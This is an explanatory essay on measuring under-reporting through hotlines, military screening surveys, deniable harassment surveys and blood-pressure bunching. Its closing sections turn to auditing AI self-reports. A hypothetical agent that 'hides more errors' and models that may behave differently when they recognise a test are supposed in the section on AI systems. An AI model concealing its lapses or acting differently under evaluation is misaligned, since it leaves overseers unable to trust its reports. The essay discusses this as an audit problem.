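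The true mix of minor and fatal accidents may change. A recession could reduce back strains, for instance, without changing the hazards that kill people. Boone and van Ours find that deaths rise when more of the workforce is in manufacturing and construction, so the fatal accident rate at least responds to real danger. Matching accidents to independent records would be a more direct check. Most single workplaces also have too few deaths to give a stable ratio.

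The ratio of no-harm to fatal incidents can also fall because staff report more fatal incidents, as happened when England changed its reporting system. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) gives monthly averages for the old system and its replacement. No-harm reports rose by 3.4%, while reports of fatal incidents more than doubled, from 558 to 1,273 a month. The ratio therefore fell from 258 no-harm incidents for each fatal one to 117. Someone who relied on the ratio alone might wrongly conclude that staff had stopped reporting more than half of no-harm incidents.

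NHS England thinks it unlikely that harm really increased. Under the old system, hospitals checked the harm grading before they uploaded a report, whereas reports now arrive immediately from staff who may not know the new form well. Hospitals may also be giving less priority to minor incidents. That would be a loss of reports, but the severity ratio can't distinguish it from the changes in grading. The ratio works best when severity doesn't depend on the reporter's judgement.

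### Busy hotlines and later lawsuits

Another approach is to compare the number of reports with later events that reporters do not control. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million internal whistleblowing reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were lower. If report volume mainly reflected misconduct, those companies should have had more legal trouble.

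CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives the size of the effect in an earlier draft. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's use of its reporting system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less in settlements. The draft measured use by the number of reports and two other indicators. It found no sign that companies with heavier use of their systems had more complaints to outside regulators.

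These results don't prove that reports prevent lawsuits. The companies that used their systems most were also older and more profitable, and those with weak governance used them less, so good management could produce both busy hotlines and fewer lawsuits. Someone checking whether people are holding back reports can still treat a quiet hotline as a mild warning, whatever the cause, but a difference of a few per cent in lawsuits is weak evidence about any one company.

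Hospitals in England showed no reliable link between report counts and legal claims, but the counts may still have been informative. A count rises when more goes wrong and also when people report more freely. If more going wrong leads to more claims and freer reporting leads to fewer, the two effects can cancel out.

### A floor under the count

In the worked example, a count of 29 was too low for better health alone to explain. The same reasoning gives a general test for channels in which everyone answers the same question. The equation for Y can also be written as

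Y = N × [f + p × (s − f)]

If people with the condition are at least as likely to say yes as people without it, the count is lowest when nobody has the condition. That minimum is N × f, which is 50 in the worked example.

Chance can push a count a little below the floor. With no cases and an unchanged false-alarm rate, a count of 38 or lower would occur about 4% of the time, but 29 or lower would occur less than once in a thousand. A receiver might therefore treat a count below about 39 as a warning.

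The receiver can run this test without checking any no answers, so verification bias, which distorts many other measures, does not affect it. Checking the 125 original yes answers would have revealed 80 true cases and 45 false alarms. At most 920 people could then have been free of the condition, so the false-alarm rate was at least 45/920, or 4.9%, and the floor was at least 49.

The test assumes that better health would not change the false-alarm rate. This assumption can fail if most false alarms come from people with borderline symptoms, because a healthier population would have fewer such people. The test also assumes that the receiver asks a comparable group the same question and that people do not stop filling in the form.

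A count below the floor shows that reporting has changed, but not necessarily for the worse. A clearer question could lower the count just by reducing false alarms. A count above the floor doesn't rule out a loss of reports from real cases. If 80 of 100 cases go unreported, a count of 65 is still above the floor.

The floor is close to zero for voluntary incident logs because staff rarely file a report when nothing has happened. The test is therefore much better suited to screening questionnaires than to hospital incident systems or company hotlines.

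### AI systems that answer every time

A nurse can decide not to file a report, but an AI system usually answers whenever someone asks it a question. A coding agent that ends every task with a report will produce 1,000 reports for 1,000 tasks, however honest they are. The number of reports then depends on the person asking. (A system that can raise a concern without being asked is more like the nurse, and its silence can mean something.)

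Counting admissions of error is only slightly better, because admissions fall when a system makes fewer errors as well as when it hides more of them. What an auditor needs is the number of admissions per known lapse. Suppose developers test three versions of an agent on the same 1,000 tasks and know from logs which tasks went wrong:

| Version | Known lapses | Lapses admitted | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
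| Original | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Makes fewer errors | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Hides more errors | 100 | 24 | 24% |

The last two versions make the same number of admissions, but only one of them has become less candid. The admission rate is the share of verified lapses that the system admits, also called sensitivity. Auditors also need the rate of false admissions on tasks that went well, because a system that apologised after every task would have a perfect admission rate, but its apologies would not show which tasks had gone wrong.

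The rate is reliable only if the known lapses are representative of all lapses. If auditors find mainly crude mistakes, and the agent admits those more readily than subtle ones, the rate will be too high. Small samples also make the rate imprecise. With 40 lapses, an observed rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Developers can plant lapses to get a larger sample, though an agent may behave differently if it recognises the test. For inner states, auditors usually have no list of known cases, so they can count how often a model says it is distressed but cannot work out what share of real distress it reports.

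## Asking the same people in a safer way

Asking the same people the same question twice, at about the same time, can separate silence from better health, since the number of cases will hardly have changed in between. A *parallel channel* is a second way of asking under different consequences, such as an anonymous form that people fill in alongside an official one. (The nearest equivalent for an AI model is to ask it a question once as itself and once as a simulated person.)

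Suppose a share p of people have a condition. The official form has sensitivity s₁, the safer form has sensitivity s₂, and nobody without the condition says yes on either. The two yes rates are then p × s₁ and p × s₂, so

official rate / safer rate = s₁ / s₂

The unknown p cancels out. If 1% say yes officially and 4% say yes on the safer form, the official channel finds a quarter as many cases as the safer one. The official channel finds at most a quarter of all cases, because s₂ cannot be more than 1.

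False alarms spoil this neat result. If the two forms have false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂, the gap between their yes rates is

gap = p × (s₂ − s₁) + (1 − p) × (f₂ − f₁)

Only the first term measures lost reports. When a condition is rare, the second term has far more weight, so a slight rise in false alarms on the safer form can look like a large loss of reports on the official one.

### Soldiers, police officers and patients

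The US Army screens soldiers for mental health problems when they return from deployment, and their answers go on their medical records. In 2008 Colonel Christopher Warner and eight colleagues also gave soldiers from one infantry brigade an anonymous survey with the same questions. Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* (2011) gives these results:

| What soldiers reported | Official screening | Anonymous survey | Ratio |
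|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.9 |
| Depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 4.2% | 12.1% | 2.9 |
| Worry about conflict with family | 5.4% | 8.6% | 1.6 |

Soldiers had reason to worry that reporting symptoms would hurt their careers and their standing with comrades. Many also believed it would delay their journey home, although a former Army psychiatrist told Psychiatric News that this was never official policy. People respond to the credibility policy they think exists, so a false rumour about it can damage a reporting channel as much as an actual policy would.

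Of the 3,502 soldiers who went through the official screening, the researchers invited 2,500 to take the anonymous survey and 1,712 did. Troubled soldiers may have been more willing to take part, which could explain much of the gap, but not all of it. The 4.7% who reported suicidal thoughts in the survey come to about 80 people. Even if none of the other 1,790 soldiers had such thoughts, the rate for the whole group would be 2.3%, nearly double the official figure.

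A later Army study, *Under Reporting of Suicide Ideation in US Army Population Screening* (Vannoy, Andrews and colleagues, 2017), found that 5.1% of soldiers reported suicidal thoughts on an anonymous questionnaire, 3.0% on a research questionnaire linked to their health assessment, and 0.9% in the assessment itself, where a clinician asked them in person. Linking the answers to the soldier therefore seems to reduce disclosures by about 40%, and the official interview seems to reduce the remainder by about 70%. SPRC's *Underreporting of Suicidal Ideation among U.S. Army Personnel* (2018) points out that the timing and wording of the questions also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

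Among the soldiers who disclosed suicidal thoughts anonymously, 56.4% had told nobody, so asking their friends or commanders would have missed more than half. Vannoy and colleagues conclude that the Army's screening identifies only one in seven soldiers with suicidal thoughts, though the rounded rates give closer to one in six. Both figures assume that every soldier with suicidal thoughts disclosed them on the anonymous questionnaire.

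Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) came closer to varying only anonymity. For *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, they visited UK forces in Iraq and alternately handed out two versions of a questionnaire, only one of which asked for a name, address and service number. Of the 612 people they approached, 611 completed it, so selective participation is not a concern. Probable PTSD appeared in 4.8% of the anonymous group (15 people) and 1.7% of the identifiable group (5 people). With so few cases, the data are consistent with anything from a slight increase in the odds to a more than eightfold increase.

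Symptoms of common mental disorders were also more frequent on the anonymous form, at 22.9% against 18.1%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Fear and colleagues call the contrast with PTSD puzzling and suggest that personnel may see PTSD as a greater sign of weakness. The contrast may not need explaining, because the gap for common disorders was wider in percentage points (4.8 against 3.1), and the study was too small to show that the two gaps had different causes. The study probably also understates how often symptoms go unreported in an official screening. Both groups were told that commanders would not see individual answers and that nobody would be referred for care, so the consequences of answering were nearly the same whether or not the form asked for a name.

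People were also more likely to report stigma on the anonymous form, where 46.6% agreed that others would see them as weak if they sought help, compared with 34.2% on the identifiable form. An organisation that asks named staff whether they are afraid to speak may therefore underestimate how many are. However, only three of the eleven statements, including this one, showed a difference, and the researchers did not correct for testing so many.

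Anonymous forms usually prevent researchers from comparing each person's two answers. In *Mental health screening amongst police officers* (Marshall, Milligan-Saville and colleagues, 2021), researchers used staff numbers to link the answers of 90 Australian officers, who answered identical questions for their employer and then, within six weeks, for a university that promised confidentiality. Officers told their employer about only 76.3% of the symptoms they reported to the university. The figure was 64.9% for constables and senior constables, and 81.6% for inspectors and superintendents.

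Even a loss smaller than the Army's matters in screening, because programmes count people above a cut-off, and somebody just above it can fall below by hiding very little. Marshall and colleagues argue that lowering the cut-off would not solve the problem, because the officers with the most severe symptoms hid the largest share. The third of officers with the fewest symptoms disclosed 84.1% of them, compared with 70.3% for the third with the most. Some of this difference could be chance. If the researchers sorted officers by their university scores, the top third would include people who happened to have a bad week and would tend to score lower at any other time. The employer also always asked first, which may have made officers more aware of their symptoms by the time the university asked.

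Hospitals and clinics show similar gaps. In *Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent*, 10.4% of patients disclosed to research assistants and 5.6% to clinicians. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them by telephone within 24 hours. Suicidal thoughts can pass within a day, so not every denial was false.

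### Deniability in a garment factory

Anonymity protects reporters only while nobody can work out who said what. Workers may reasonably doubt that a promise of confidentiality will be kept, especially if their employer is paying attention to the answers. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a form of protection that would still work if the answers leaked. It used deliberate errors in recording the answers, as Chassang and Padró i Miquel had proposed.

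Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from two plants of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer, outside working hours. They asked whether the worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. About half the workers answered directly. Before the others answered, interviewers told them that the system would record every yes correctly but would change some no answers to yes, so that at least one answer in five would be recorded as a complaint. A worker whose yes leaked could then say that the system had changed it from a no.

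The correction for this noise is the one used earlier for complaint records, but simpler because the system never changes a yes. If r is the share of workers who say yes and π the share of no answers that the system flips, then

r = (recorded share − π) / (1 − π)

Suppose 60 of 1,000 workers say yes and the system changes 20% of the other 940 answers from no to yes, which adds 188. The records then show 248 complaints, and the formula gives the true rate of yes answers as (0.248 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.06, or 6%. If a supervisor stole the list and punished everyone on it, roughly three in four of those punished would not have complained. Senior managers learn how common harassment is but not which workers need help.

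The flips could easily obscure such a small rate. If the system decided each flip independently, the number of flips would vary by chance, and in this example that variation alone would give the 6% estimate a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Boudreau and colleagues instead aimed to flip exactly two answers in every ten, choosing the positions before anyone answered. Fixing the number of flips would cut that standard error to about 0.4 points.

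An older technique, randomised response, has respondents add the noise themselves. They might roll a die in private and say yes on a one or a two, whatever the truth. Frightened people often ignore the instruction and say no, which makes the prevalence estimate wrong and takes away deniability from anyone who does say yes. Having the system randomly flip answers prevents this, but workers then have to trust whoever runs it.

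When interviewers asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threats. Deniability raised these rates by 290%, 271% and 45%. The direct rates come from the most basic version of the survey. Combining all versions gives slightly different figures, which can be set beside what workers had told the factory:

| Type of harassment | Reported through the factory's own channels | Direct question | Deniable question |
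|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 1.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

The factory's own channels had picked up between a sixth and just over a quarter of what the deniable survey found. (The first column counts only workers who also reported harassment when asked directly, because interviewers could not put the follow-up question to the others.)

The experiment also tested two gentler remedies. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies before the sensitive questions, and some did not ask for the worker's production team or supervisor. Neither reliably increased reporting. The chat may have made women more willing to report and men less so, as all the interviewers were women, but the evidence for this is weak. Workers may have doubted that leaving out their team hid much from an employer who had supplied their phone numbers.

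Boudreau and colleagues checked in two ways whether deniability itself increased reporting or the longer script simply sounded reassuring. About 9% of workers in the deniable group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, but treating all of them as having said no still left increases of 3.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Interviewers also asked every worker directly about another sensitive matter, whether a supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers who had just answered the deniable questions were no more likely to say yes, which suggests that their candour depended on the protection. The researchers still cannot rule out that the wording contributed to the increases, and they suggest trying the same script with only one forced yes in a hundred.

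The results also deserve some suspicion because the increases were almost identical, at 4.5 percentage points for threats, 4.4 for physical harassment and 4.8 for sexual harassment. If something unnoticed had added extra yes records in the deniable version, it would have produced the same pattern. The question about leave could not be used to detect this because everyone answered it directly. The researchers found one interviewer who had entered answers incorrectly, and they dropped her 101 surveys. Among men the increases were less even, at about 12, 6 and 9 points, which counts against a constant recording error, but few men took part.

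The recovered answers are also relevant to rules that require more than one accuser. At least one surveyed worker reported sexual harassment in 40% of teams, but only 8% of those teams had a second worker who reported it. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that a firm that waited for corroboration would ignore most cases. More of these teams may have had a second victim, because the estimate is based on about seven workers per team and the average team had 53.

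### Reporters who say they held back

A gap between two channels shows that answers differ, but not why. Researchers can also go back to the reporters and ask whether they changed their answers.

Knorr and Ammerman (2025) did this in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* with people who had recently had suicidal thoughts. The participants had answered three short smartphone surveys a day for 30 days. If they rated an active suicidal thought at 3 or more out of 5, a researcher tried to phone them within 12 hours to assess their risk. Of the 81 people who afterwards remembered having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 48 (59%) said they had understated or hidden the thoughts at least once, and 26 had done so repeatedly.

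Most people who had considered altering their answers did not want the call. About half feared that emergency services would come to check on them, and about a third feared being taken to hospital against their will. None of the 78 calls the researchers completed led to police involvement or a hospital stay. The researchers had explained the procedure in detail beforehand, but this did not remove the fear.

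Understating was most common, at 65%, among people who had completed two or more calls. They may have learned to understate to avoid another call, or they may just have had more suicidal thoughts to understate. When people had reported stronger thoughts than usual, their next rating, on a scale from 4 to 20, was on average 0.27 points lower after a call than without one. Knorr and Ammerman treat this as a small benefit, but it could equally be a small loss of candour, since someone who has just taken an unwanted call has a new reason to report less.

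These admissions are also self-reports to the same research team, so some people may still have hidden that they concealed anything. Some participants also forgot what they had reported. Of the 92 who had reported some suicidal thoughts in the daily surveys, 11 did not recall doing so. Not everyone wanted the consequences removed. Of the 43 people who gave a usable answer about what would make them comfortable reporting, 23 wanted the researchers to drop or stop requiring a safety procedure such as the call, but three said that knowing someone would check on them helped.

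Therapy clients describe similar fears. Strobel (2026), in *When the clinician becomes the manager*, argues that patients who expect coercion may hide suicidal intent while appearing to cooperate with treatment. Strobel cites *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), in which Matthew Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 66 clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts to explain why in short essays, then sorted the answers by motive. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy. Involuntary hospitalisation was the main fear, and clients expected it even for mild thoughts. Shame and embarrassment came second. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospital were somehow reduced or controlled.

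So the 70% is about 46 people, with a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points even if the 66 were a random sample of concealers. Blanchard's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, which Farber supervised, gives a similar figure of nearly three-quarters among 107 concealers. The two samples probably overlap, so the thesis adds little independent support. Blanchard also warns that men and minorities were under-represented and that nobody knows how many of the clients were at serious risk.

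People also stay silent for reasons other than fear. For *I just held it to myself*, Kobylski, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people who had been suicidal during pregnancy or in the year after birth. Many feared a doctor would judge them unfit mothers, and one denied feeling unwell so that nobody would take her child away. But some thought the clinician could not help them, and some did not think the word "suicidal" described them. These last two groups, like the nurses who did not know how to report, might stay silent even under a gentler policy.

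### When the higher figure is wrong

Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012), in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*, reject researchers' common assumption that the channel with more admissions is the more honest one. People who know their answers can't be traced have less reason to lie, but also less reason to take care. The British Psychological Society quotes their warning that anonymity may license half-hearted answers from students who fill in questionnaires as a course requirement.

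A little carelessness can create a large gap. If 7% of respondents tick yes or no at random, a true rate of 1.2% appears as 4.6%, which is almost exactly the difference that Warner and colleagues found for suicidal thoughts. Random ticking adds roughly the same number of percentage points to every rare answer. In the Army data, the gap was 3.5 points for suicidal thoughts and 3.2 for family conflict, close to what careless answering would produce. The 7.9-point gap for depression or PTSD fits less well, although random answers may have a different effect on a result that combines several questions.

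The soldiers' own explanations also don't account for the whole gap. Judging by the two rates for depression or PTSD, the official screening missed about two-thirds of cases. Yet only 20.3% of the soldiers who screened positive said they were uncomfortable answering honestly there. Some may have hidden symptoms without thinking of it as discomfort, but it would be rash to attribute the whole gap to fear.

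An auditor can test for careless answers by adding a question about something rare and harmless to both forms, such as whether the respondent keeps a pet snake. Nobody has a reason to hide this from an employer. If more people also report owning a snake on the safer form, the excess shows how much careless answers are inflating its other figures.

Two measures can also disagree when people answer carefully. In *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality On Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts*, Anestis and Green (2015) gave 789 US National Guard members two measures of suicidal thoughts, only one of which could lead to a referral. Members were more likely to disclose only on the measure that could not lead to a referral than only on the one that could (61.5% against 39.0%). Fear of referral cannot explain the 39.0%, so some of the 61.5% probably also reflects differences between the measures.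 Anestis and Green did not switch the order of the measures for half the participants, which would have helped.

Random assignment to the two channels does not guarantee that similar people will answer. *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate* describes a randomised trial that posted questionnaires to 324 male veterans with one of three levels of privacy. Response rates were similar, between 56% and 63%, but the men who replied differed in their characteristics between conditions. Comparing each person's own answers avoids this problem and can be done without names. *The Airman's Edge Project*, a US military suicide-prevention programme, had people build a code from their answers to personal questions. Such codes can match up to 92.7% of responses across surveys.

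Carelessness makes the gap too wide, but distrust of both channels makes it too narrow, because someone who falsely says no both to the employer and on the anonymous form adds nothing to it. In *Size of LGBT Population and Magnitude of Anti-Gay Sentiment*, Coffman, Coffman and Ericson found substantial under-reporting of sexual identity and behaviour even under anonymous and very private conditions. The simple ratio suggests that the Army's official screening found 26% of the soldiers with suicidal thoughts, but if the anonymous survey had found only half of those soldiers, the screening would have found about 13%.

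Researchers sometimes estimate this hidden group from answers that people have less reason to guard. *Detecting Potential Underreporting of Suicide Ideation Among U.S. Military Personnel* used questions about hopelessness, feeling like a burden and not belonging, and its model predicted suicidal thoughts in about 10% of the people who had reported none. The estimate depends on the model, which had to learn the link between hopelessness and suicidal thoughts from people willing to report both. Checking answers against later events is a harder test. In *Predicting suicide attempts among US Army soldiers* (2025), soldiers who had denied being suicidal at their health assessment accounted for 95% of suicide attempts in the following six months, though some may have answered truthfully at the time.

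## Answers that bunch at what is acceptable

Economists call it *pooling* when people in different situations give the same answer. An auditor who cannot check any single report may still see pooling in the distribution of answers, which cluster at the acceptable one. People may stop using some of the options, or choose ratings just on the safe side of a threshold. Written reports may repeat the same stock phrases, and every unit in an organisation may report full compliance.

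Suppose a clinic asks 1,000 patients to rate their distress. It then introduces a compulsory phone call for anyone who answers "moderate" or "severe", and asks again.

| Answer | Before the calls | After the calls | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Mild | 300 | 560 | +260 |
| Moderate | 200 | 30 | −170 |
| Severe | 100 | 10 | −90 |

The *excess mass* is how many more answers than expected fall on the safe side of the threshold. Here it is 260, which equals the number missing from the other side. This suggests that people have moved their answers across the threshold, like the smartphone-survey participants who kept their ratings low to avoid a call. If patients had recovered instead, some of those with mild distress should have recovered too, and the number of "none" answers should have grown.

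Entropy measures the loss of variety. The formula given earlier for the state also works for the answers, and here it falls from 1.85 bits to 1.22, out of a possible 2 bits for four options. A report cannot remove more uncertainty than its answers contain:

I(S;R) ≤ H(R)

So low entropy limits how informative the answers can be. In the earlier example of a thousand people, that limit dropped from 0.54 to 0.19 bits, while the information conveyed dropped from 0.21 to 0.04 bits. High entropy doesn't guarantee that answers are informative, because patients who chose their answers by rolling a die would give varied answers that conveyed no information.

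Auditors often have no data from before the policy, so they have to estimate what the answers would have looked like without it. They can base the estimate on values further from the threshold or on reporters who had no chance to adjust their answers. Researchers have tried both methods with blood pressure data.

### Blood pressures just below a threshold

In 2004 the UK began paying general practitioners partly by results. One measure was the share of patients with high blood pressure whose reading was 150/90 mmHg or lower, so a doctor who saw a systolic pressure (the first number) of 152 and wrote 150 would have helped the practice's income.

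But doctors were already rounding blood pressure readings. In *End-digit preference in blood pressure recordings of patients with ischaemic heart disease*, de Lusignan, Belsey and colleagues examined 85,000 readings that English practices recorded between 2001 and 2003, and found that 64% of systolic readings ended in zero, against the 10% expected by chance. With so much rounding, a cluster at exactly 150 would be weak evidence that payment influenced the readings.

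A cluster at a less round number is stronger evidence of distorted reporting. A later analysis of ten years of British records linked payment targets to more blood pressure readings ending in the even digit just below the target. The odds of such a systolic reading were 1.47 times as high in diabetes and 1.65 times as high in chronic kidney disease. If 10% of readings would otherwise have ended in that digit, an increase of 1.65 times in the odds would raise the share to about 15%. Better treatment is an unlikely explanation, because blood pressure varies too much between readings for a doctor to steer patients to one number.

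The effect on the records overall was probably small. NICE's *Review of QOF indicators* (2011) summarises a study of 470,725 British patients with high blood pressure, which found that the payments had no detectable effect on the share with controlled pressure. If doctors had moved many readings below the target, recorded control should have jumped. Rounding may still be a sign of poor care. Greiver, Kalia and colleagues found in *Trends in end digit preference for blood pressure* that Canadian and British practices that rounded more recorded lower average pressures but had more cardiovascular events.

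Patients also slightly alter the readings they report when a threshold has consequences. *Are self-reported telemonitored blood pressure readings affected by end-digit preference* (Parker, Paterson and colleagues, 2018) studied Scottish patients who measured their own blood pressure at home and texted in the numbers. A reading of 135/85 or above usually triggered an alert. The researchers compared these readings with those from an earlier trial in which the monitor sent each result automatically. They restricted both groups to patients whose typical pressure was near the threshold.

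| Reading just below the alert | Texted by the patient | Sent automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic 134 | 6.3% | 4.1% |
| Diastolic 84 | 8.8% | 5.5% |

The excess at 134 is about 340 of 15,484 texted readings. Parker and colleagues consider this too few to matter clinically. They also mention that some patients who get a high reading measure again until they get an acceptable one. The numbers these patients send are genuine, but the doctor never sees the high readings that came before them. An auditor who looked only for invented numbers would miss this.

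*Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* found that automated devices in 11 US clinics cut the share of systolic readings ending in zero from 32.8% to 12.4%. But 138, the last even number below the common threshold of 140, still appeared more often than expected, particularly among the final measurements of some patients' visits. Repeated measurement may also explain this excess.

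Even clear bunching can leave the motive uncertain. *Terminal Digit Preference and Threshold Avoidance in Digital Blood Pressure Measurements* (von Dadelszen, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from 51,875 women in Africa and South Asia, most of them pregnant. In trials in four countries, health workers had to refer a woman for care if her systolic reading was 140 or more. The researchers fitted a curve to the number of readings at each value and tested whether allowing a break at 140 improved the fit.

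Readings of 140, the threshold, were unusually rare in Mozambique and Pakistan but not in Nigeria, while in India there were weaker signs of a preference for 140. Von Dadelszen and colleagues wonder whether some health workers wanted to avoid the extra work that a diagnosis brings. But readings of 140 were also unusually rare in a separate observational study in Mozambique in which that value triggered no action, so habit or training must explain at least some of the pattern there.

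They also suggest that a coloured warning light on the Nigerian device, visible to everyone in the room, discouraged health workers from altering the number. That is plausible, but the observational study in Mozambique used the same type of device and still found avoidance.

The most conspicuous heap in these data was at a diastolic value of 62, which made up 6.6% of readings. Nobody gains anything by recording 62, and the researchers attribute the heap to an error in the devices' software.

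Before blaming a policy for a heap of answers, an auditor should check whether similar heaps appear where nothing is at stake. In *Assessing the reliability of self-reported weight for the management of heart failure*, 38.6% of the weights patients reported were multiples of five, about twice the expected rate. Those heaps recurred along the whole scale, which suggests rounding. A policy is a better explanation when the heap lies on one side of the policy's threshold, a matching gap lies on the other, and both move when the threshold moves.

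### Units that all report full compliance

Organisations often ask units to confirm that they have met a requirement. The acceptable answer is then 100%, and a reviewer would examine how much the units' answers differ.

Suppose 50 army companies of 100 soldiers must each complete a course, and every soldier independently has a 5% chance of missing it. Completion rates should average 95%, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points between companies. Fewer than one company in a hundred would reach 100%. If all 50 report 100%, either they arranged catch-up sessions or the reports do not reflect attendance. An auditor cannot tell which from the spread alone, and also needs to know whether full compliance was possible.

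US Army companies often could not meet all their requirements. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) cites a 2002 study which found that company commanders had to provide 297 days of training a year but had only 256 days available. A company that did nothing else could complete at most 86% of the training, unless some sessions counted towards two requirements. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could finish all their mandatory training and administrative tasks in the cycle that prepares units for deployment.

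The compliance figures officers gave their superiors were almost always 100%. Wong and Gerras, two retired officers at the US Army War College, talked to scores of officers about how this happened. One captain described squads of nine whose smartest member took an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another found his platoon sergeant printing certificates with other people's names on them. Officers also routinely invented dates for counselling sessions that never took place, taking care to avoid weekends.

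Most of the people who received these reports knew the figures were unreliable. Staff officers at the Pentagon had filed such reports themselves earlier in their careers, and one said, "Nobody believes the data". They weren't misled by the figures, but they still couldn't tell from them which units were untrained. If every unit reports 100%, the reports contain no information about how the units differ.

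Written reports lost information in a similar way. Units in Afghanistan and Iraq had to prepare a storyboard, or illustrated account, of every significant event. One officer said that after a couple of months he saved his old storyboards and pasted from them whenever something similar happened. An auditor could look for this by measuring how much text successive reports share, though honest reports of similar events will also repeat some text.

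Ratings that vary can also mislead. Officers said that commanders arriving in a war zone rated local partner forces as unready, then raised the ratings before going home. A check for bunching would have passed these ratings because they varied, but they followed the American unit's deployment schedule rather than the partner's ability.

Wong and Gerras did not take a random sample of officers or check individual reports, so they cannot say what share of reports were false. Their case rests on the gap between the time required and the time available, which doesn't depend on anyone's candour. That matters because many officers first insisted that they had never filed a false report and conceded otherwise only after about 20 minutes. A short questionnaire would probably have recorded only the denials.

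### AI systems that deny having inner states

Developers also have views about which answers are acceptable when people ask an AI system about itself, and post-training can build those views into the system. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) looked for the effects of this training in 4,595 conversations with 115 language models, about 40 per model.

Every conversation had three steps:

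1. The model chose a creative writing prompt purely for its own enjoyment.
2. It wrote a response to that prompt.
3. It described the texture or quality of its thinking during the task, then placed it on 16 scales, such as "automatic" to "intentional".

An AI judge labelled whether the model denied having preferences at the first question or experiences at the survey in the third step, and people checked a sample of the labels. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and experiences in 18.0%. Among conversations that began with a denial, 52% to 63% had a later one, compared with 10% to 16% of the rest.

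The averages hide large differences between models. Using a denial rate of 25% as the dividing line, DeTure sorted them into four groups:

| Pattern | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom deny at either point | 84 | Meta's Llama models |
| Engage at first, then deny in the survey | 17 | GPT-5.1 (5% to 85%); Kimi-K2.5 (2.5% to 100%) |
| Deny at first, then engage | 7 | |
| Often deny at both points | 7 | Most of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family (82% to 95% at each point) |

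For GPT-5.1, this is a rise from about 2 conversations in 40 to about 34, far more than chance could produce. Models from the same developer also tended to behave alike, which suggests that training choices strongly influence their answers.

DeTure goes further and argues that the denials are misreports. On this view, a model that says it has no preferences and then picks a prompt has contradicted itself, and training it to deny preferences may make its other self-reports less reliable. The claim of contradiction has some merit if "preference" just means a consistent tendency to choose some things over others. But picking a prompt on request does not establish such a tendency, and having one would not show that the model experiences anything.

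The change from engagement to denial isn't necessarily a contradiction either. The first question was a request for a writing prompt, which a model can supply without claiming to enjoy it. The survey question was about what the model's thinking was like. A system with no experiences could honestly answer the first and deny the premise of the second. Showing that the survey format itself causes denial would require asking the same question in both formats.

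DeTure also notes that models which denied having preferences often proposed writing about thresholds, lost archives or impossible sensations, and reads these themes as disguised talk of consciousness. The analysis covered 100 prompts from these models but included no comparison set from models that had made no denials. Libraries and dreamlike spaces are common in imaginative writing, so their appearance may have more to do with the fiction the models learned from than with anything training suppressed.

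DeTure acknowledges having no independent measure of whether any model is conscious, and says the benchmark measures whether self-reports are coherent, not accurate. But the benchmark's public ranking gives the highest scores to the models that deny experience least. A model that never denies experience answers as uniformly as one that always denies it, so neither model's answers would reveal whether the underlying state differed from case to case.

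### Distress in someone else's voice

Denial is only one of the acceptable answers. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) proposes that post-training adds a warm, absorbed personality that finds meaning in things, and separately restricts claims of troubling states such as distress, loss of control or a desire for power. The researchers measure the two effects with a 48-item questionnaire. Scale A covers the troubling claims and scale B the pleasant ones, each scored from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). Models answer each item in a new conversation, so earlier answers cannot influence later ones.

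They gave the questionnaire to 206 models with public weights, and 183 gave enough usable answers to score. These included 67 pairs of the same model before and after post-training. Scores on B rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average, and the average rose for all 11 developers. An auditor who counted only denials would miss this shift, because here the acceptable answer is yes.

Scores on A changed by 0.04 on average, but individual models rose by as much as 0.41 or fell by as much as 0.39. One Qwen model fell from 0.47 to 0.08, while a similar model from the previous generation rose. Among post-trained models, larger ones tended to score lower on A (a correlation of −0.42), but size had little relation to the score before post-training (+0.11). Plisiecki and colleagues did not predict this pattern in advance and want to see it confirmed on new models.

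Some of the change between models before and after post-training may also come from the answer format. Models without post-training don't reliably follow a chat format, so the researchers had to force them to answer with a number on the scale, while post-trained models answered in a chat and could refuse. The effect of size on A among post-trained models doesn't have this problem, because those models all answered in a chat.

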